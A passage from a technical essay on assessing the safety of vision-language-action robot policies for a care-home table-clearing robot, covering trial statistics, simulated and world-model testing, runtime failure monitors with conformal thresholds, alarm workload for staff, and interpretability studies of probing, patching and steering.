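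In a separate part of the study, each VLA trained on 100 demonstrations of each task, recorded at the test site, and then had 25 trials. Some policies improved greatly. π0.5 averaged 84% on one single-arm robot and 93.6% on a two-armed one. But success on one task poorly predicted success on another. LingBot-VLA v2, for example, opened a drawer in all 25 trials but never put a marker in a holder. The rankings from the first part of the study also poorly predicted the rankings after this training. An approver should therefore ask for tests of the exact policy the manufacturer will install, on the tasks it will do.

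These studies are large for robotics but small for judging safety. Each comparison in RoboColosseum consists of two runs, so there were 11,398 runs in all. Even if one policy had done that many tasks at real tables without endangering anyone, by the rule of three its rate of dangerous events could still be as high as 1 in 3,800 tasks, or about eight a day across the invented fleet.

### Successful tasks that endanger someone

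Suppose the resident leans forward to read a label just as the robot picks up her mug. The gripper swings past 2 cm from her face at 1.0 m/s and puts the mug in the tray. The testers record a success, but they would have recorded a failure if the robot had stopped and left the mug on the table.

The unfiltered policies in the PACS experiments completed most of their tasks but moved too fast near a person in every trial. Training a policy for a higher success rate may not reduce such violations.

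Evaluators can even favour the wrong behaviour. Atreya and colleagues found that they often gave two policies the same score for progress but preferred one because it moved more swiftly or confidently. Neither speed nor confidence is necessarily an advantage when a robot is working near someone's hand. The policies in the trial had also passed a screening, in which a trained evaluator watched for dangerous behaviour and was ready to intervene. Screening is a sensible way to protect the robots, but it means the published runs leave out the policies an approver would most want to know about.

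In RoboColosseum, evaluators could stop a run that might damage the robot or nearby objects, and that run scored zero. They stopped the LingBot policy for safety after one attempt at opening a drawer with the two-armed robot, and Nguyen and colleagues gave it zero for all 25 planned trials. The same policy also scored zero on the marker task, but without a safety stop. The difference is given in a footnote, but it can't be seen in the scores or in an average over several tasks.

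Testers can measure danger separately by scoring how far each motion stayed inside a written limit. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to judge robot behaviour, describes such scores. If the gripper must stay 10 cm from a resident's hand, a closest approach of 11 cm scores +1 cm and one of 6 cm scores −4 cm. Every task gives testers useful information, even without an accident, because a policy that regularly finishes with only 1 cm to spare needs attention before it hurts anyone.

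Near misses are only a rough guide to the injury rate, however. The distances will show if the policy usually moves a little too close to people, but if it occasionally fails to respond to a hand at all, the first sign may be a collision.

### Simulated and generated trials

Computers can run far more trials than a laboratory. A thousand simulations at ten times real speed would complete 3 million hours in 12.5 days. The rule of three would then bound the simulated robot's failure rate. But if the simulator leaves out a cause of injury that occurs once every 100,000 hours in real homes, the real robot's injury rate could be ten times the limit even after a perfect result in simulation.

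Simulators can also be too pessimistic. The Toyota team found that policies did better on the real robot than in simulation on two tasks. In the first, turning a mug the right way up, the simulator probably cut off runs that would have succeeded with more time. The team had no explanation for the second, putting a kiwi fruit in the middle of a table. Both tasks involved rigid or nearly rigid objects, which are much easier to simulate than a loose sleeve or a frightened person.

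Learned world models, a newer option, are networks that predict what the robot's cameras will see after each action. The policy acts on a generated image, the world model generates the next one, and this repeats without a robot. Engineers can add a new object to the first image without building a physical model of it.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google's Gemini Robotics team tested robot policies in video generated by Google's Veo model. Wan and colleagues describe tests in ordinary scenes, unfamiliar scenes and scenes meant to provoke unsafe behaviour, with a person judging every generated video. The team checked the method against more than 1,600 real runs of eight versions of its policy on five tasks. They reported that the generated runs accurately predicted the versions' relative performance.

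A correct ranking helps a developer choose between versions, but an approver needs the actual failure rate, which a ranking doesn't provide. A world model that showed only half of each policy's failures would still rank the policies correctly.

The most dangerous error is a generated run that succeeds where the real robot would have failed. For example, the gripper might close just beside the mug's handle, and the video might show the mug rising anyway. Wan and colleagues point out that such errors make a policy look better than it is. Without a real run for comparison, a person has to judge from the video whether it shows what would have happened. Some developers train another model to copy these judgements, which adds another source of error. A video also doesn't measure force, so a gripper that brushes a hand may look the same as one that crushes it.

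To measure how often a world model misses harmful outcomes, engineers need real harmful outcomes to compare it with. To show with 95% confidence that the model reproduces at least 95% of them, it would have to reproduce 59 out of 59. If a harmful outcome occurs once per million hours, waiting for 59 is impractical, so engineers would have to stage them with dummies and assume that the model does equally well on accidents they didn't stage.

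### Searching for hard cases

Testers can also make better use of real trials by choosing situations in which the policy is likely to fail. Suppose they suspect that it reaches past the resident's hand when low sun falls on a white mug. They set up this scene 100 times and see 4 dangerous motions. If records from homes show that the scene occurs in 1 task in 200, it contributes

$$\frac{1}{200} \times \frac{4}{100} = \frac{1}{5{,}000}$$

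dangerous motions per task, or six a day across the fleet. With randomly chosen tasks, the testers would have needed about 15,000 to be 95% sure of seeing even one. The estimate depends on the 1 in 200, though, which varies from home to home. A resident who sits by a west-facing window and owns only white mugs may face the problem every evening.

If the testers find nothing, the result is harder to interpret. They may have tried the wrong things, and a scene that looks harder to a person may not be harder for the policy. In one of the Toyota team's simulated tasks, turning a cup upside down, the broadly trained policy left the robot in its starting position throughout 89 of 200 runs under normal conditions. This didn't happen when the team changed the scene to make the test harder, so testers who tried only the changed scene would have missed the fault.

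A list of hard cases also loses value as developers use it. Once they have retrained the policy on the white mug in low sun, a good result there shows only that they fixed that scene. Atreya and colleagues similarly note that rankings can stop reflecting real performance when developers optimise for them. An approver can keep some cases secret, or ask a separate team to find new ones for testing the final version.

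### What an execution guarantee covers

Engineers could try to keep a policy in situations where it is known to work instead of testing it everywhere. In *To Do or Not to Do*, Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026) propose an "execution guarantee" that a policy learned from demonstrations will achieve its best attainable success rate as long as the robot stays within a certain region.

The region consists of gripper poses (positions and angles) from which a camera on the arm can see the target and the policy can recognise it. To find these poses, the engineers generate thousands of slight variations on the poses in the demonstrations. They render the camera's view from each one using a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene. They pass each image through the part of the policy that processes vision and measure how far the output is from the outputs for the training images. A pose belongs to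 the region if the target is in view and this distance is small enough.

While the robot works, a recovery controller changes each command only as much as needed to keep the arm inside the region. It resembles the barrier filter described earlier, except that the boundary separates familiar views from unfamiliar ones. The proof relies on a 1942 theorem by Mitio Nagumo, which here means that the arm will never leave the region if, at every point on the edge, its velocity points inwards or along the edge.

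Ahmed and colleagues tested two policies on a real arm that picked up a sweet and dropped it into a bin. The policies succeeded in 50% to 70% of runs on their own, and in 82% to 87% with a recovery controller that kept the camera's view familiar. When the researchers disturbed the arm or added new objects, the policies succeeded in 42% to 58% of runs without the controller and 79% to 84% with it.

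But a robot that stays inside the region can still fail more than one time in ten. The guarantee doesn't cover what happens in those runs, and its definition of safety doesn't account for people. A pose with the gripper pressed against the resident's wrist can lie inside the region if the mug is visible and the view looks familiar. The recovery controller might push the arm towards her to get a better view of the mug.

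The method also assumes that nothing hides the target unless it did so in the demonstrations. At a table, the resident's hand hides the mug when she reaches for it, which is when she most needs protection. Ahmed and colleagues leave moving targets to future work. An approver would mainly use such a region to keep the robot's camera views closer to those in the tests, so that the test results apply to more of its work. The robot would still need a separate safeguard for the person.

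### When separate tests need fewer trials

Testing parts separately can greatly reduce the number of trials if an injury requires two failures at once. Suppose a safeguard blocks all but 1 in 1,000 dangerous commands, and its failures are independent of the policy's. Collision injuries then stay below one per million hours if the policy issues fewer than one dangerous command per 1,000 hours. To establish both rates, the test team needs 3,000 hours without a dangerous command and 3,000 staged approaches in which the safeguard works every time. Ten laboratory robots could complete the hours in 12.5 days, and the approaches would take 50 hours at one a minute. The team could then be at least 90% confident that both rates are within their limits.

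This depends on the policy being reasonably good. A policy that issues a dangerous command in every task issues 15 an hour. The safeguard must then fail less than once in 15 million dangerous commands, and the team needs 45 million staged approaches to test this.

Separate tests don't reduce the number of trials if any one failure is enough to cause an injury. Suppose a modular robot has no safeguard, and an error in perception, planning or control can send the gripper into the resident's hand. The three failure rates add rather than multiply, so each part has to meet a third of the limit, and showing that it does takes 9 million hours without a failure instead of 3 million. A modular design may still be faster to test, because engineers can run a person detector on recorded video much faster than a robot can clear tables.

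A shared cause can make both layers fail together, as the low sun did with the detector and the backup stop. If a tenth of the policy's dangerous commands had such a cause, the fleet would injure someone about every five days, even though both layers had passed their tests. Butler and Finelli raised this objection to running several independently written programs in case one fails. They argued that experiments cannot confirm that the programs fail independently at the very low failure rates such systems need.

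An approver can look for shared causes of failure by testing the safeguard in scenes where the policy issues dangerous commands. But a policy that passes the 3,000-hour test has produced no such scenes, so the team has to search for hard cases that provoke dangerous commands and check whether the safeguard works in each one. If it works in 30 out of 30, it could still fail in up to a tenth of such scenes, by the rule of three. This result rules out the worst kinds of shared failure but doesn't support the figure of 1 in 1,000.

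Separate tests don't help with the tea spill, which neither safeguard can prevent. If the approver allows one scald per million hours and relies on the policy alone to prevent it, the test team again needs 3 million hours of testing. Changing the job would be much easier. Staff could take away hot drinks before the robot starts, or the care home could use cups with leakproof lids.

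## Monitoring the policy while it runs

Tests before approval can't cover every table the robot will clear. A runtime monitor, which watches a running policy and raises an alarm when failure looks likely, could catch some of the failures they miss. In a modular robot, it can check intermediate results against simple rules, such as the one that stops the arm when a forearm appears to move at 12 m/s. An end-to-end policy produces no such results, so the monitor has to use the camera images, the commanded motions and the numbers inside the network.

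### What a monitor can read

Each layer of the policy's network turns its input into a list of numbers, called features. A monitor can compare these with the features that the training demonstrations produced, without anyone knowing what they mean. If a feature averaged 2.0 in training with a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 4.0 is four standard deviations from normal. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, combine 1,024 features into one score,

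$$d^2 = (f-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu),$$

where $f$ is the current list of features, $\mu$ is their average in training and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary together. An earlier monitor, FAIL-Detect (2025), measures unfamiliarity with an extra network trained on successful runs. But unfamiliar scenes are often harmless. A Christmas tablecloth may be unlike anything in the training data and make no difference to how the robot picks up a mug.

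Another signal is disagreement between action chunks. Suppose two successive chunks put the gripper 0.40 m and 0.46 m from the robot's base at the same moment. VLA-FAIL's second score divides this 6 cm gap by the distance the gripper covers in the overlapping part of the chunk, so the gap counts ten times as much in a 3 cm movement as in a 30 cm one. It then averages over successive chunks, because a single change of plan is normal. Real-time chunking, which fixes the first part of each new chunk in advance, would hide some of this disagreement.

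Sentinel (2024) had already compared successive chunks, but it sampled many possible chunks at each step and compared their distributions across steps. FIPER (2025) measures how much the sampled chunks vary and combines this with a test for unfamiliar images.

A robot can also fail while its features look familiar and its motions look smooth, for example by reaching for the same mug again and again. A monitor can detect this from a lack of progress. In *Progress Probes P^2*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) fit a linear formula that estimates from the policy's features how much of the task remains. If a task normally takes 240 seconds, half should remain after 120. If the estimate at that point is 80%, the robot is about 72 seconds behind. The monitor raises an alarm once the delay passes a threshold. A robot that correctly waits for the resident to move her hand also falls behind, so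 the monitor can raise false alarms near people.

The fourth signal comes from a world model, which predicts the result of a proposed action. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) first trains a network to estimate from the camera images how likely the run is to fail. A second network takes the proposed action chunk and predicts what the first network's summary of the scene will be afterwards, which gives a risk estimate before the arm moves. The prediction depends on the action, since the second network's accuracy fell from 76% to 67% when Liu and colleagues swapped in chunks from other runs of the same task.

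ReAP and SAFE (2025) both learn from failed runs as well as successful ones. SAFE trains a classifier on the policy's features and labels every moment of a failed run "failure", including the minutes before anything went wrong. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor to score the worst moment of a failed run higher than the worst moment of a successful one. The training also finds where the score rises most sharply in a failed run, then pushes scores up after that point and down before it. The monitor can then find roughly when a failure began, even though people have labelled only how each run ended.

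| Monitor | What it reads | Needs failed runs | Tests on real arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect | Unfamiliar features | No | Later reruns by other teams |
| FIPER | Unfamiliar images, scattered chunks | No | Later reruns by other teams |
| SAFE | Policy's features | Yes | Later reruns by other teams |
| VLA-FAIL | Unfamiliar features, inconsistent chunks | No | Six tasks, two VLAs |
| Progress Probes | Progress, from the policy's features | No | Six tasks, one VLA |
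| Hide-and-Seek | Policy's action features | Yes | Cube and kitchen tasks, one VLA |
| ReAP | Images and the proposed chunk | Yes | Three tasks, one VLA |

All the real-arm tests in the table used the VLA π0.5, and the VLA-FAIL tests also used a smaller VLA called X-VLA. The tasks included stacking blocks, putting cubes in a drawer and folding cloth.

### How many failures they detect

Liu and colleagues ran several monitors on the same recordings of a real arm. The next table gives each monitor's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed runs with an alarm and the share of successful runs without one. Guessing scores 50%. The last column shows how much of a failed run had passed, on average, before the first alarm, with a missed failure counted as 100%. Those figures come from simulations with up to four combinations of policy and tasks.

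| Monitor | Fold cloth | Stack plates | Pick cubes | First alarm, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel's chunk comparison | 61% | 72% | 55% | 24–35% |
| FAIL-Detect | 65% | 89% | 63% | 45–81% |
| FIPER | 51% | 76% | 80% | 49–81% |
| SAFE | 69% | 89% | 68% | 38–72% |
| ReAP | 71% | 90% | 80% | 31–59% |

ReAP did best or tied for best on every real task, but its own developers ran the comparison. The ranking of the other methods also changes between laboratories. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that FAIL-Detect separated failed moments from successful ones better than SAFE on five of six different tasks, although of the two, only SAFE had learned from failed runs.

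In its developers' own tests on a real arm, Hide-and-Seek had a balanced accuracy of 91% to 97%, including on tasks that were not in its training data. In the same experiments, one version of SAFE scored 99% on familiar cube tasks and 80% on unfamiliar ones. Residents will keep asking the robot to do new tasks, so an approver should ask for results on tasks that were not in the monitor's training data.

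These scores are also somewhat generous, because Park and colleagues count any alarm during a run that eventually fails as a detection, even if nothing had gone wrong when the alarm went off.

### Setting the threshold

Each of these monitors produces a score and triggers an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Most of the developers set that threshold with conformal prediction, which uses past runs to bound the alarm's error rate if new runs resemble the old ones.

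Suppose engineers record nine successful runs of the table-clearing robot and note the highest score in each. In order, these are

0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.21, 0.22, 0.26, 0.31, 0.38 and 0.55.

They want an alarm in at most 20% of successful runs. For $n$ runs and a false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th lowest score, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

Here $k$ is $10 \times 0.8 = 8$, so the threshold is 0.38. If the next successful run is like the first nine, its highest score is equally likely to fall into any of the ten gaps below, between and above their highest scores, however the scores are distributed. Two of those gaps are above 0.38, so the chance of a false alarm is 20%.

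For a 10% rate, the threshold would be the highest score, 0.55. For 5%, $k$ would be 10, but there is no tenth score. Engineers need at least 19 successful runs for a 5% rate and 99 for a 1% rate.

The guarantee covers only false alarms in successful runs. A monitor whose scores were random numbers could meet it and still miss most failures. The guarantee also limits only the average false-alarm rate over many possible sets of calibration runs, so the rate for any one set may be higher. If engineers use the highest of 20 calibration scores as the threshold, there is a 5% chance the true false-alarm rate is above 14%, since $0.86^{20}$ is about 0.05.

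Seligmann and colleagues calibrated each of VLA-FAIL's two scores for a 5% false-alarm rate, using 20 successful runs per task. On real tasks, the combined monitor detected between 33% and 100% of failures and gave false alarms in between 0% and 33% of successful runs. With π0.5 on the drawer task, it detected 69% of failures and gave false alarms in 33% of successful runs. The small calibration sets probably explain much of this spread. The monitor also raises an alarm when either score crosses its threshold, so its combined false-alarm rate can reach nearly 10% even if each score's rate is 5%.

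Distribution shift removes the guarantee. Suppose the robot moves to a home with low evening sun, and the unfamiliar light adds 0.2 to every score. Six of the nine original runs would then exceed 0.38, so about two-thirds of successful tasks would trigger an alarm. A shift can also lower the scores of failed runs, and the monitor would miss failures without any sign of a change. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only approximately when they calibrate on familiar tasks and test on new ones.

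Recalibrating in each home would help. At 60 tasks a day, the robot could collect 99 successful runs in about two days, but someone would have to check that each one succeeded.

### What the alarms mean for staff

Suppose the table-clearing robot fails in 1% of its 60 daily tasks, and its monitor detects 90% of failures and gives false alarms in 5% of successful tasks. With a balanced accuracy of 92.5%, it would be better than any monitor in Liu and colleagues' real-arm comparison. Each day it produces

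$$60 \times 0.01 \times 0.90 = 0.54 \text{ real alarms}$$

and

$$60 \times 0.99 \times 0.05 = 2.97 \text{ false ones}.$$

That is about 3.5 alarms a day, of which 15% are real. The monitor also misses one failure about every 17 days.

A carer who checks every alarm would find nothing wrong more than five times out of six. If each check takes five minutes, staff in a home with ten of these robots would spend nearly three hours a day on checks. They would have good reason to dismiss alarms without looking, and would then miss the real one that comes about every other day.

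The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how often the policy fails. At the 44% failure rate in Figure's home trial, the same monitor would give about 25 alarms a day, and 93% of them would be real. Published tests usually use policies that fail often. In one of VLA-FAIL's tasks, for example, every alarm was real, but the policy succeeded in only 21% of runs. As a policy improves, a larger share of the alarms will be false unless the monitor improves too.

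If the failure rate is 1% and the monitor still detects 90% of failures, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.9% for half of the alarms to be real. Alternatively, a slower check could decide which alarms reach a person. If this check passed on 90% of the real alarms and 20% of the false ones, staff would get about one alarm a day, and 45% would be real. This assumes that the monitor and the slower check make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if both use the same camera.

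### Whether the warning comes in time

An alarm is useful only if there is still time to act on it. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how many failures three monitors had detected by each quarter of a simulated run, with false alarms held at 5%.

| Monitor | First quarter | Halfway | Three quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probes | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE, current moment only | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
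| SAFE, with memory of earlier moments | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |

None of the monitors had detected more than 37% of the failures by the halfway point, which is two minutes into a four-minute task. Late detection may be acceptable when the failure is an uncleared table, since the robot can try again, but it's no use if the robot drops a mug in the first minute.

The delay between the start of a failure and the alarm is a better measure than how much of the run has passed. Park and colleagues used an AI model to mark when each failure began in simulated runs of the VLA OpenVLA. On average, failures began 40.1% of the way through, and Hide-and-Seek's score rose most sharply at 41.7%. Those figures are close, but in a four-minute task the difference would be about four seconds, while a mug that slips from 10 cm above the table lands in 0.14 s.

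A monitor has even less time to prevent contact with a person. The invented robot needs 0.4 s to react and stop. If its monitor reads the policy's features, it gets new features only when the policy computes a new chunk, perhaps every 0.13 s, and π0.5 with VLA-FAIL takes about 0.08 s to compute each chunk. The danger must therefore be visible in the camera image about 0.6 s before contact. At full speed the gripper travels 0.46 m in that time, nearly twice the distance between the mug and the resident's hand. The force limits and the backup stop don't have to wait for the policy, so the robot should rely on them to protect the hand.

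In simulation, ReAP's action-based prediction raised its first alarm only slightly earlier than its image-based detector, by between 0.5% and 4.4% of the run. In a four-minute task, that would be between 1 and 11 seconds, which is enough time to put down a mug. We can infer little from this about how quickly the monitor would react to a sudden movement.

### What should follow an alarm

Stopping is the simplest response to an alarm. It suits an empty gripper in free space, but it may not be safe when the arm is holding a full cup or pressing on the resident's sleeve. Something other than the policy should therefore choose the response, because the alarm means the policy may be failing.

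A simple controller could instead reverse the arm along the path it just took, at low speed and with the force cap still in place. This path was free a moment ago, though the resident may have moved into it since. If the gripper has caught her sleeve, it should open before the arm retreats. If the gripper is holding a cup of hot tea, the controller should keep the cup level and lower it onto a clear part of the table.

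Asking for help works best when the robot's instruction is unclear. KnowNo (2023) introduced a calibrated way to decide when to ask, for robots whose plans come from a language model. The model lists possible next steps and scores each one, and conformal prediction removes the unlikely ones. The robot acts if only one step is left and asks for help if there are several. For example, if there are two mugs on the table and the resident says "take my mug", the robot would ask which one she means. The calibration bounds how often the correct step is missing from the remaining options, provided that new requests resemble those used for calibration.

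A VLA that outputs only motion produces no such list of options. When one of its features has an odd value, the robot can't turn that into a question the resident could answer. It could still ask something general, such as "Shall I carry on?", but she may not know what the problem is.

The robot can also hand control to a remote operator, as the makers of NEO plan for difficult chores. Wan and colleagues distinguish systems in which a person watches and decides when to take over from those in which a monitor requests help. ThriftyDAgger is of the second type. It requests help when a situation is unfamiliar or likely to end in failure, within a limit on how often it may interrupt people. An operator who has been doing something else needs time to understand the scene, so the robot has to be in a safe position before the handover begins.

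The best first response to most alarms is probably to slow down or pause briefly in a safe position. Three false alarms a day would then delay the robot by a few seconds each, and it could ask for help only when an alarm persists. There is still little evidence that responses like these prevent failures. In their trials on a real robot arm, Liu and colleagues recorded the alarms but let the robot carry on. Seligmann and colleagues leave for future work a system that hands control to a person after an alarm.

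### Whether cheap and early checks are less informative

In their survey *No Free Checker*, Wan and colleagues argue that every way of judging a robot trades availability against credibility. Availability covers how little effort a judgement takes, how early it comes and how often it can be repeated. Credibility is how much a good score reveals about the task. A person who watches the whole run gives a credible judgement, but watching takes a lot of effort. A signal from inside the policy takes almost no effort to obtain, but it describes the policy and is only indirectly related to what happens on the table.

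The results above give this claim mixed support, and those on running time often contradict it. Hide-and-Seek takes 0.001 s per step and had a balanced accuracy of 84% in simulation, while a general vision-language model took 2.3 s and scored 71%. Progress Probes ran more than 10,000 times faster than Robometer, a 4-billion-parameter model that Bhardwaj and colleagues had trained further on the same tasks, and separated failed runs from successful ones about as well. FIPER and Sentinel's chunk comparison sample many chunks, so both took about 0.22 s per step in Liu and colleagues' benchmark. They were often less accurate than SAFE, which added almost no time to the policy's own 0.07 s.

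The claim holds up much better on timing. In Liu and colleagues' results table, Sentinel's chunk comparison gave the earliest alarms on average, but its balanced accuracy in those simulations was only 51% to 58%. The three monitors that Bhardwaj and colleagues timed missed most failures in the first half of a run and detected many more by the end. Lowering any monitor's threshold produces earlier alarms but also more false ones.

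A better monitor can still raise alarms earlier and be more accurate. In simulation with OpenVLA, ReAP gave its first alarm after 33% of a failed run on average, with a balanced accuracy of 77%, while SAFE gave its first alarm after 64%, with a balanced accuracy of 69%. But ReAP needs failed runs for training, and someone has to produce and label them. Some of the burden that Wan and colleagues describe has therefore moved from running the monitor to building it. In all these studies, a person or a simulator also had to decide which runs had really failed, so the lightweight monitors still depend on a more credible judgement made earlier.

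### Task failure and harm to people

These monitors predict whether the robot will finish its task, not whether it will hurt someone. Engineers who label runs by outcome would count the run with the earlier swing past the resident's face as a success. Hide-and-Seek's training would then lower that swing's score, and the monitor would learn to treat it as normal.

The tea spill is a harder test because the harm comes from the task itself. In one of Bhardwaj and colleagues' real tasks, the robot had to pour coffee beans into a bowl without spilling any. They measured how often a monitor gives a failed moment a higher score than a successful one. Progress Probes scored 0.26, worse than the 0.50 expected from guessing. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that beans can spill by chance during ordinary motions and take up only a small part of the image. Oddly, the monitor scored 0.84 on this task when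 it was trained without it. With only 20 runs per task, neither figure is reliable enough for a decision about hot tea.

A monitor that reads the policy's features may also fail when the policy does. If glare hides the resident's hand, the features may look like those of an empty stretch of table, and the action chunks may agree perfectly as the gripper moves towards her. Seligmann and colleagues warn that VLA-FAIL can miss failures when both the features and the actions look consistent, and that it can't be the only protection around people. Because the monitor and the policy can fail together, an approver can't simply multiply the monitor's miss rate by the policy's failure rate.

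A monitor for harm could predict a physical quantity, such as how close the gripper will come to a person's hand. Wan and colleagues describe monitors that add a conformal margin to predictions of this kind. Suppose the monitor predicts a closest distance of 14 cm, and in 95% of past cases its prediction was no more than 5 cm too high. Subtracting that margin leaves 9 cm, so the monitor would slow the arm to respect a 10 cm limit. This method needs a measured position for the hand, which reintroduces a module boundary.

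Even then, the margin could be too small in one task in 20, or three a day per robot. By the formula above, reducing that to one task in a million would take about a million calibration runs. The fleet of 500 robots could collect them in 33 days, but only if the homes, the residents and the policy stayed much the same.

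## Inspecting the policy's internal states and its stated reasoning

The monitors in the previous section use the numbers inside a policy as a warning signal, without anyone knowing what they mean. These numbers would be far more useful to an approver if engineers could interpret them. If the network computes something like the position of the resident's forearm, engineers could perhaps find that value, check it with a tape measure and log it during operation. This would recover part of what a module boundary provides. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how computations inside a network produce its output, has several tools for this. Another approach is to train the policy to write down its plan before it moves.

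### Reading values from inside the network

The simplest tool is a linear probe. Suppose a volunteer holds her hand in 2,000 measured positions around the table, and engineers record the features $f$ of one layer of the policy for each camera image. They then choose weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$\hat d = w^\top f + b$$

comes as close as possible to the measured distance between the gripper and her hand. If they fit the formula on 1,500 of the scenes and its typical error on the other 500 is 2 cm, the layer contains the distance in an easily readable form. But if her hand was always beside the mug, the probe may have picked up the position of the mug. The engineers also need scenes in which the two are far apart.

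*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) studied five VLAs and one policy without language in more than 420,000 runs, nearly all of them simulated. The VLAs received correct, empty, negated and otherwise altered instructions. A probe on each VLA's late layers could identify the kind of instruction with over 99% accuracy, but the robots' behaviour often changed much less than this suggests. When told not to do a task, π0.5 completed it anyway in 29 of 30 runs. A robot could therefore take a resident's cup after she says "don't take my cup", even if a probe can clearly detect the negation in its internal features.

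A probe finds only what engineers look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of patterns and rewrites each set of features as a sum of a few of them:

$$f \approx \sum_i c_i v_i, \qquad \text{with only a few } c_i \text{ different from zero}.$$

Here $v_i$ is a pattern and $c_i$ is its strength. Engineers try to name each pattern by looking at the situations in which it is active. For example, one pattern might be active whenever the gripper closes on a handle. Grant and colleagues allowed 64 active patterns at a time and identified 79 concepts about motion, objects and space. They also cite an experiment in which Swann and colleagues used such patterns to change which object a real arm picked up when π0.5 had no instruction.

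A dictionary can reproduce the features accurately and still lose information needed to control the arm. In one test, Grant and colleagues averaged π0.5's features over the 50 positions in an action chunk. The dictionary still captured more than 95% of the variation in these averages, but when the policy ran on the reproduced features, its success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. The averaging had removed the difference between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

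Switching off a single pattern made no difference in 28% to 92% of concept-task combinations, depending on the model, which suggests that networks store the same information in several patterns. So if engineers see that a "hand nearby" pattern is inactive, they can't conclude that the policy has failed to register the hand. The dictionary may also lack such a pattern if nobody's hand came near the gripper in the recordings used to train it.

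### Changing values to see what the motion depends on

To find out whether the policy uses a value, engineers have to change that value and see whether the robot's behavior changes. In activation patching, they run the policy on the same image with two instructions, such as "put the mug in the left tray" and "put the mug in the right tray", and save the features from both runs. They then repeat the second run but replace one layer's features with those from the first. If the arm now moves left, that layer carries information that determines which way the arm moves.

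Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, measure the effect of patching layer $\ell$ as

$$\text{effect}(\ell) = M(a_\ell \leftarrow a_\ell^{\text{clean}}) - M(a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}),$$

where $a_\ell$ stands for the layer's features and $M$ is the policy's error compared with a demonstrated motion. Suppose the error is 0.05 with the correct instruction and 0.50 with an altered one. If patching a layer reduces it from 0.50 to 0.10, the effect is −0.40, and most of the influence of the altered words passes through that layer.

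The study applied this to the action-generating parts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a later version of NVIDIA's humanoid model. Wulff and Cangelosi took 10,000 moments from recordings of ten long simulated tasks and altered the instructions. Both models reacted relatively little when a more general word replaced a specific one, or when the instruction named an object that wasn't in the scene. They reacted strongly to reversed directions, such as "right" in place of "left", and to an empty instruction. In GR00T N1.7, the effects were concentrated in the early layers that receive the language. In π0.5, they were spread over the earliest layers and some later ones, so an assessor can't assume that the same layers are the ones to inspect in every model.

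In GR00T N1.7, reversing direction words had some of the largest effects on the motion but barely changed the overall arrangement of the features. An alarm triggered by unusual features might therefore miss a change that sends the arm the wrong way. The study measured only whether the words influence the motion, not whether the policy interprets them correctly.

Exact patching needs a separate run for every layer. A faster method, attribution patching, estimates all the effects at once from gradients, which measure how the error responds to small changes. Its estimates closely matched exact patching for GR00T N1.7 but not for π0.5. Anyone submitting attribution patching results as evidence should first check the method against exact patching on the same policy.

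Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's features throughout one simulated task. Then, throughout a second task with a different scene in front of the cameras, they wrote those features into the network that generates the model's actions. By their measure, the arm followed the first task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 runs. The figure was 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA, a smaller model.

On a real arm, π0.5 performed the old task in 44 of 52 patched runs and in none of 49 unpatched runs. The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. In all 50 runs, the patched arm still went to the recorded position and closed on the wrong block or on nothing.

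They conclude that these features specify places in the workspace instead of objects to find, which would explain why moving an object a few centimetres can make a VLA fail. But the patch replaced every action position in two of the late layers of the 18-layer network, at every moment, which comes close to replacing the motion. Without the patch, the same arm went to the object's new position. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the late layers hold coordinates, but only weakly supports the claim that the policy ignores the camera when it computes them.

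By editing the vision-language part of the network, Grant and colleagues could restore the correct choice of task in four of the five VLAs even when the policy received no instruction. Random edits of the same size had no such effect. The choice of task therefore seems to pass from one part of the network to another, roughly as it would from a task planner to a motion planner. But a probe on the vision-language part of π0.5 identified the goal correctly only 76.4% of the time, which is far too unreliable for a log of what the robot is about to do.

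Engineers can steer a robot by holding a value inside its network at a chosen level while the robot works. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) examines individual neurons, each of which adds a fixed vector to the network's running total. The researchers translated each vector into the words it makes more likely, and found that training on robot actions had repurposed fewer than a quarter of the neurons. Many of the others still corresponded to recognisable concepts.

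The researchers then picked groups of 10 or 20 neurons associated with "fast" or "slow" and set their activity to a fixed value. In simulation, OpenVLA moved the gripper 28% farther on average with a "fast" group than with a "slow" one, though in some settings the difference was close to zero. They also report steering a real arm, after training its policy on recordings in which they varied the speed and height of the motion.

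Steering shows that some internal concepts affect the motion, which a probe alone cannot show. But an approver can't use steering as a speed limit, because turning up the "slow" concept only makes large movements less likely, whereas a cap in the motor drives applies to every command.

### Information that the policy contains but does not use

*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of a gap between what a policy encodes and what it does. The researchers kept the scene the same and changed the instruction to name a different object that was visible and within the arm's reach. The table shows which object each policy then tried to pick up.

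| Policy and setting | Newly requested object | Original object |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| π0.5, real arm | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7, real arm | 4.2% | 94.2% |

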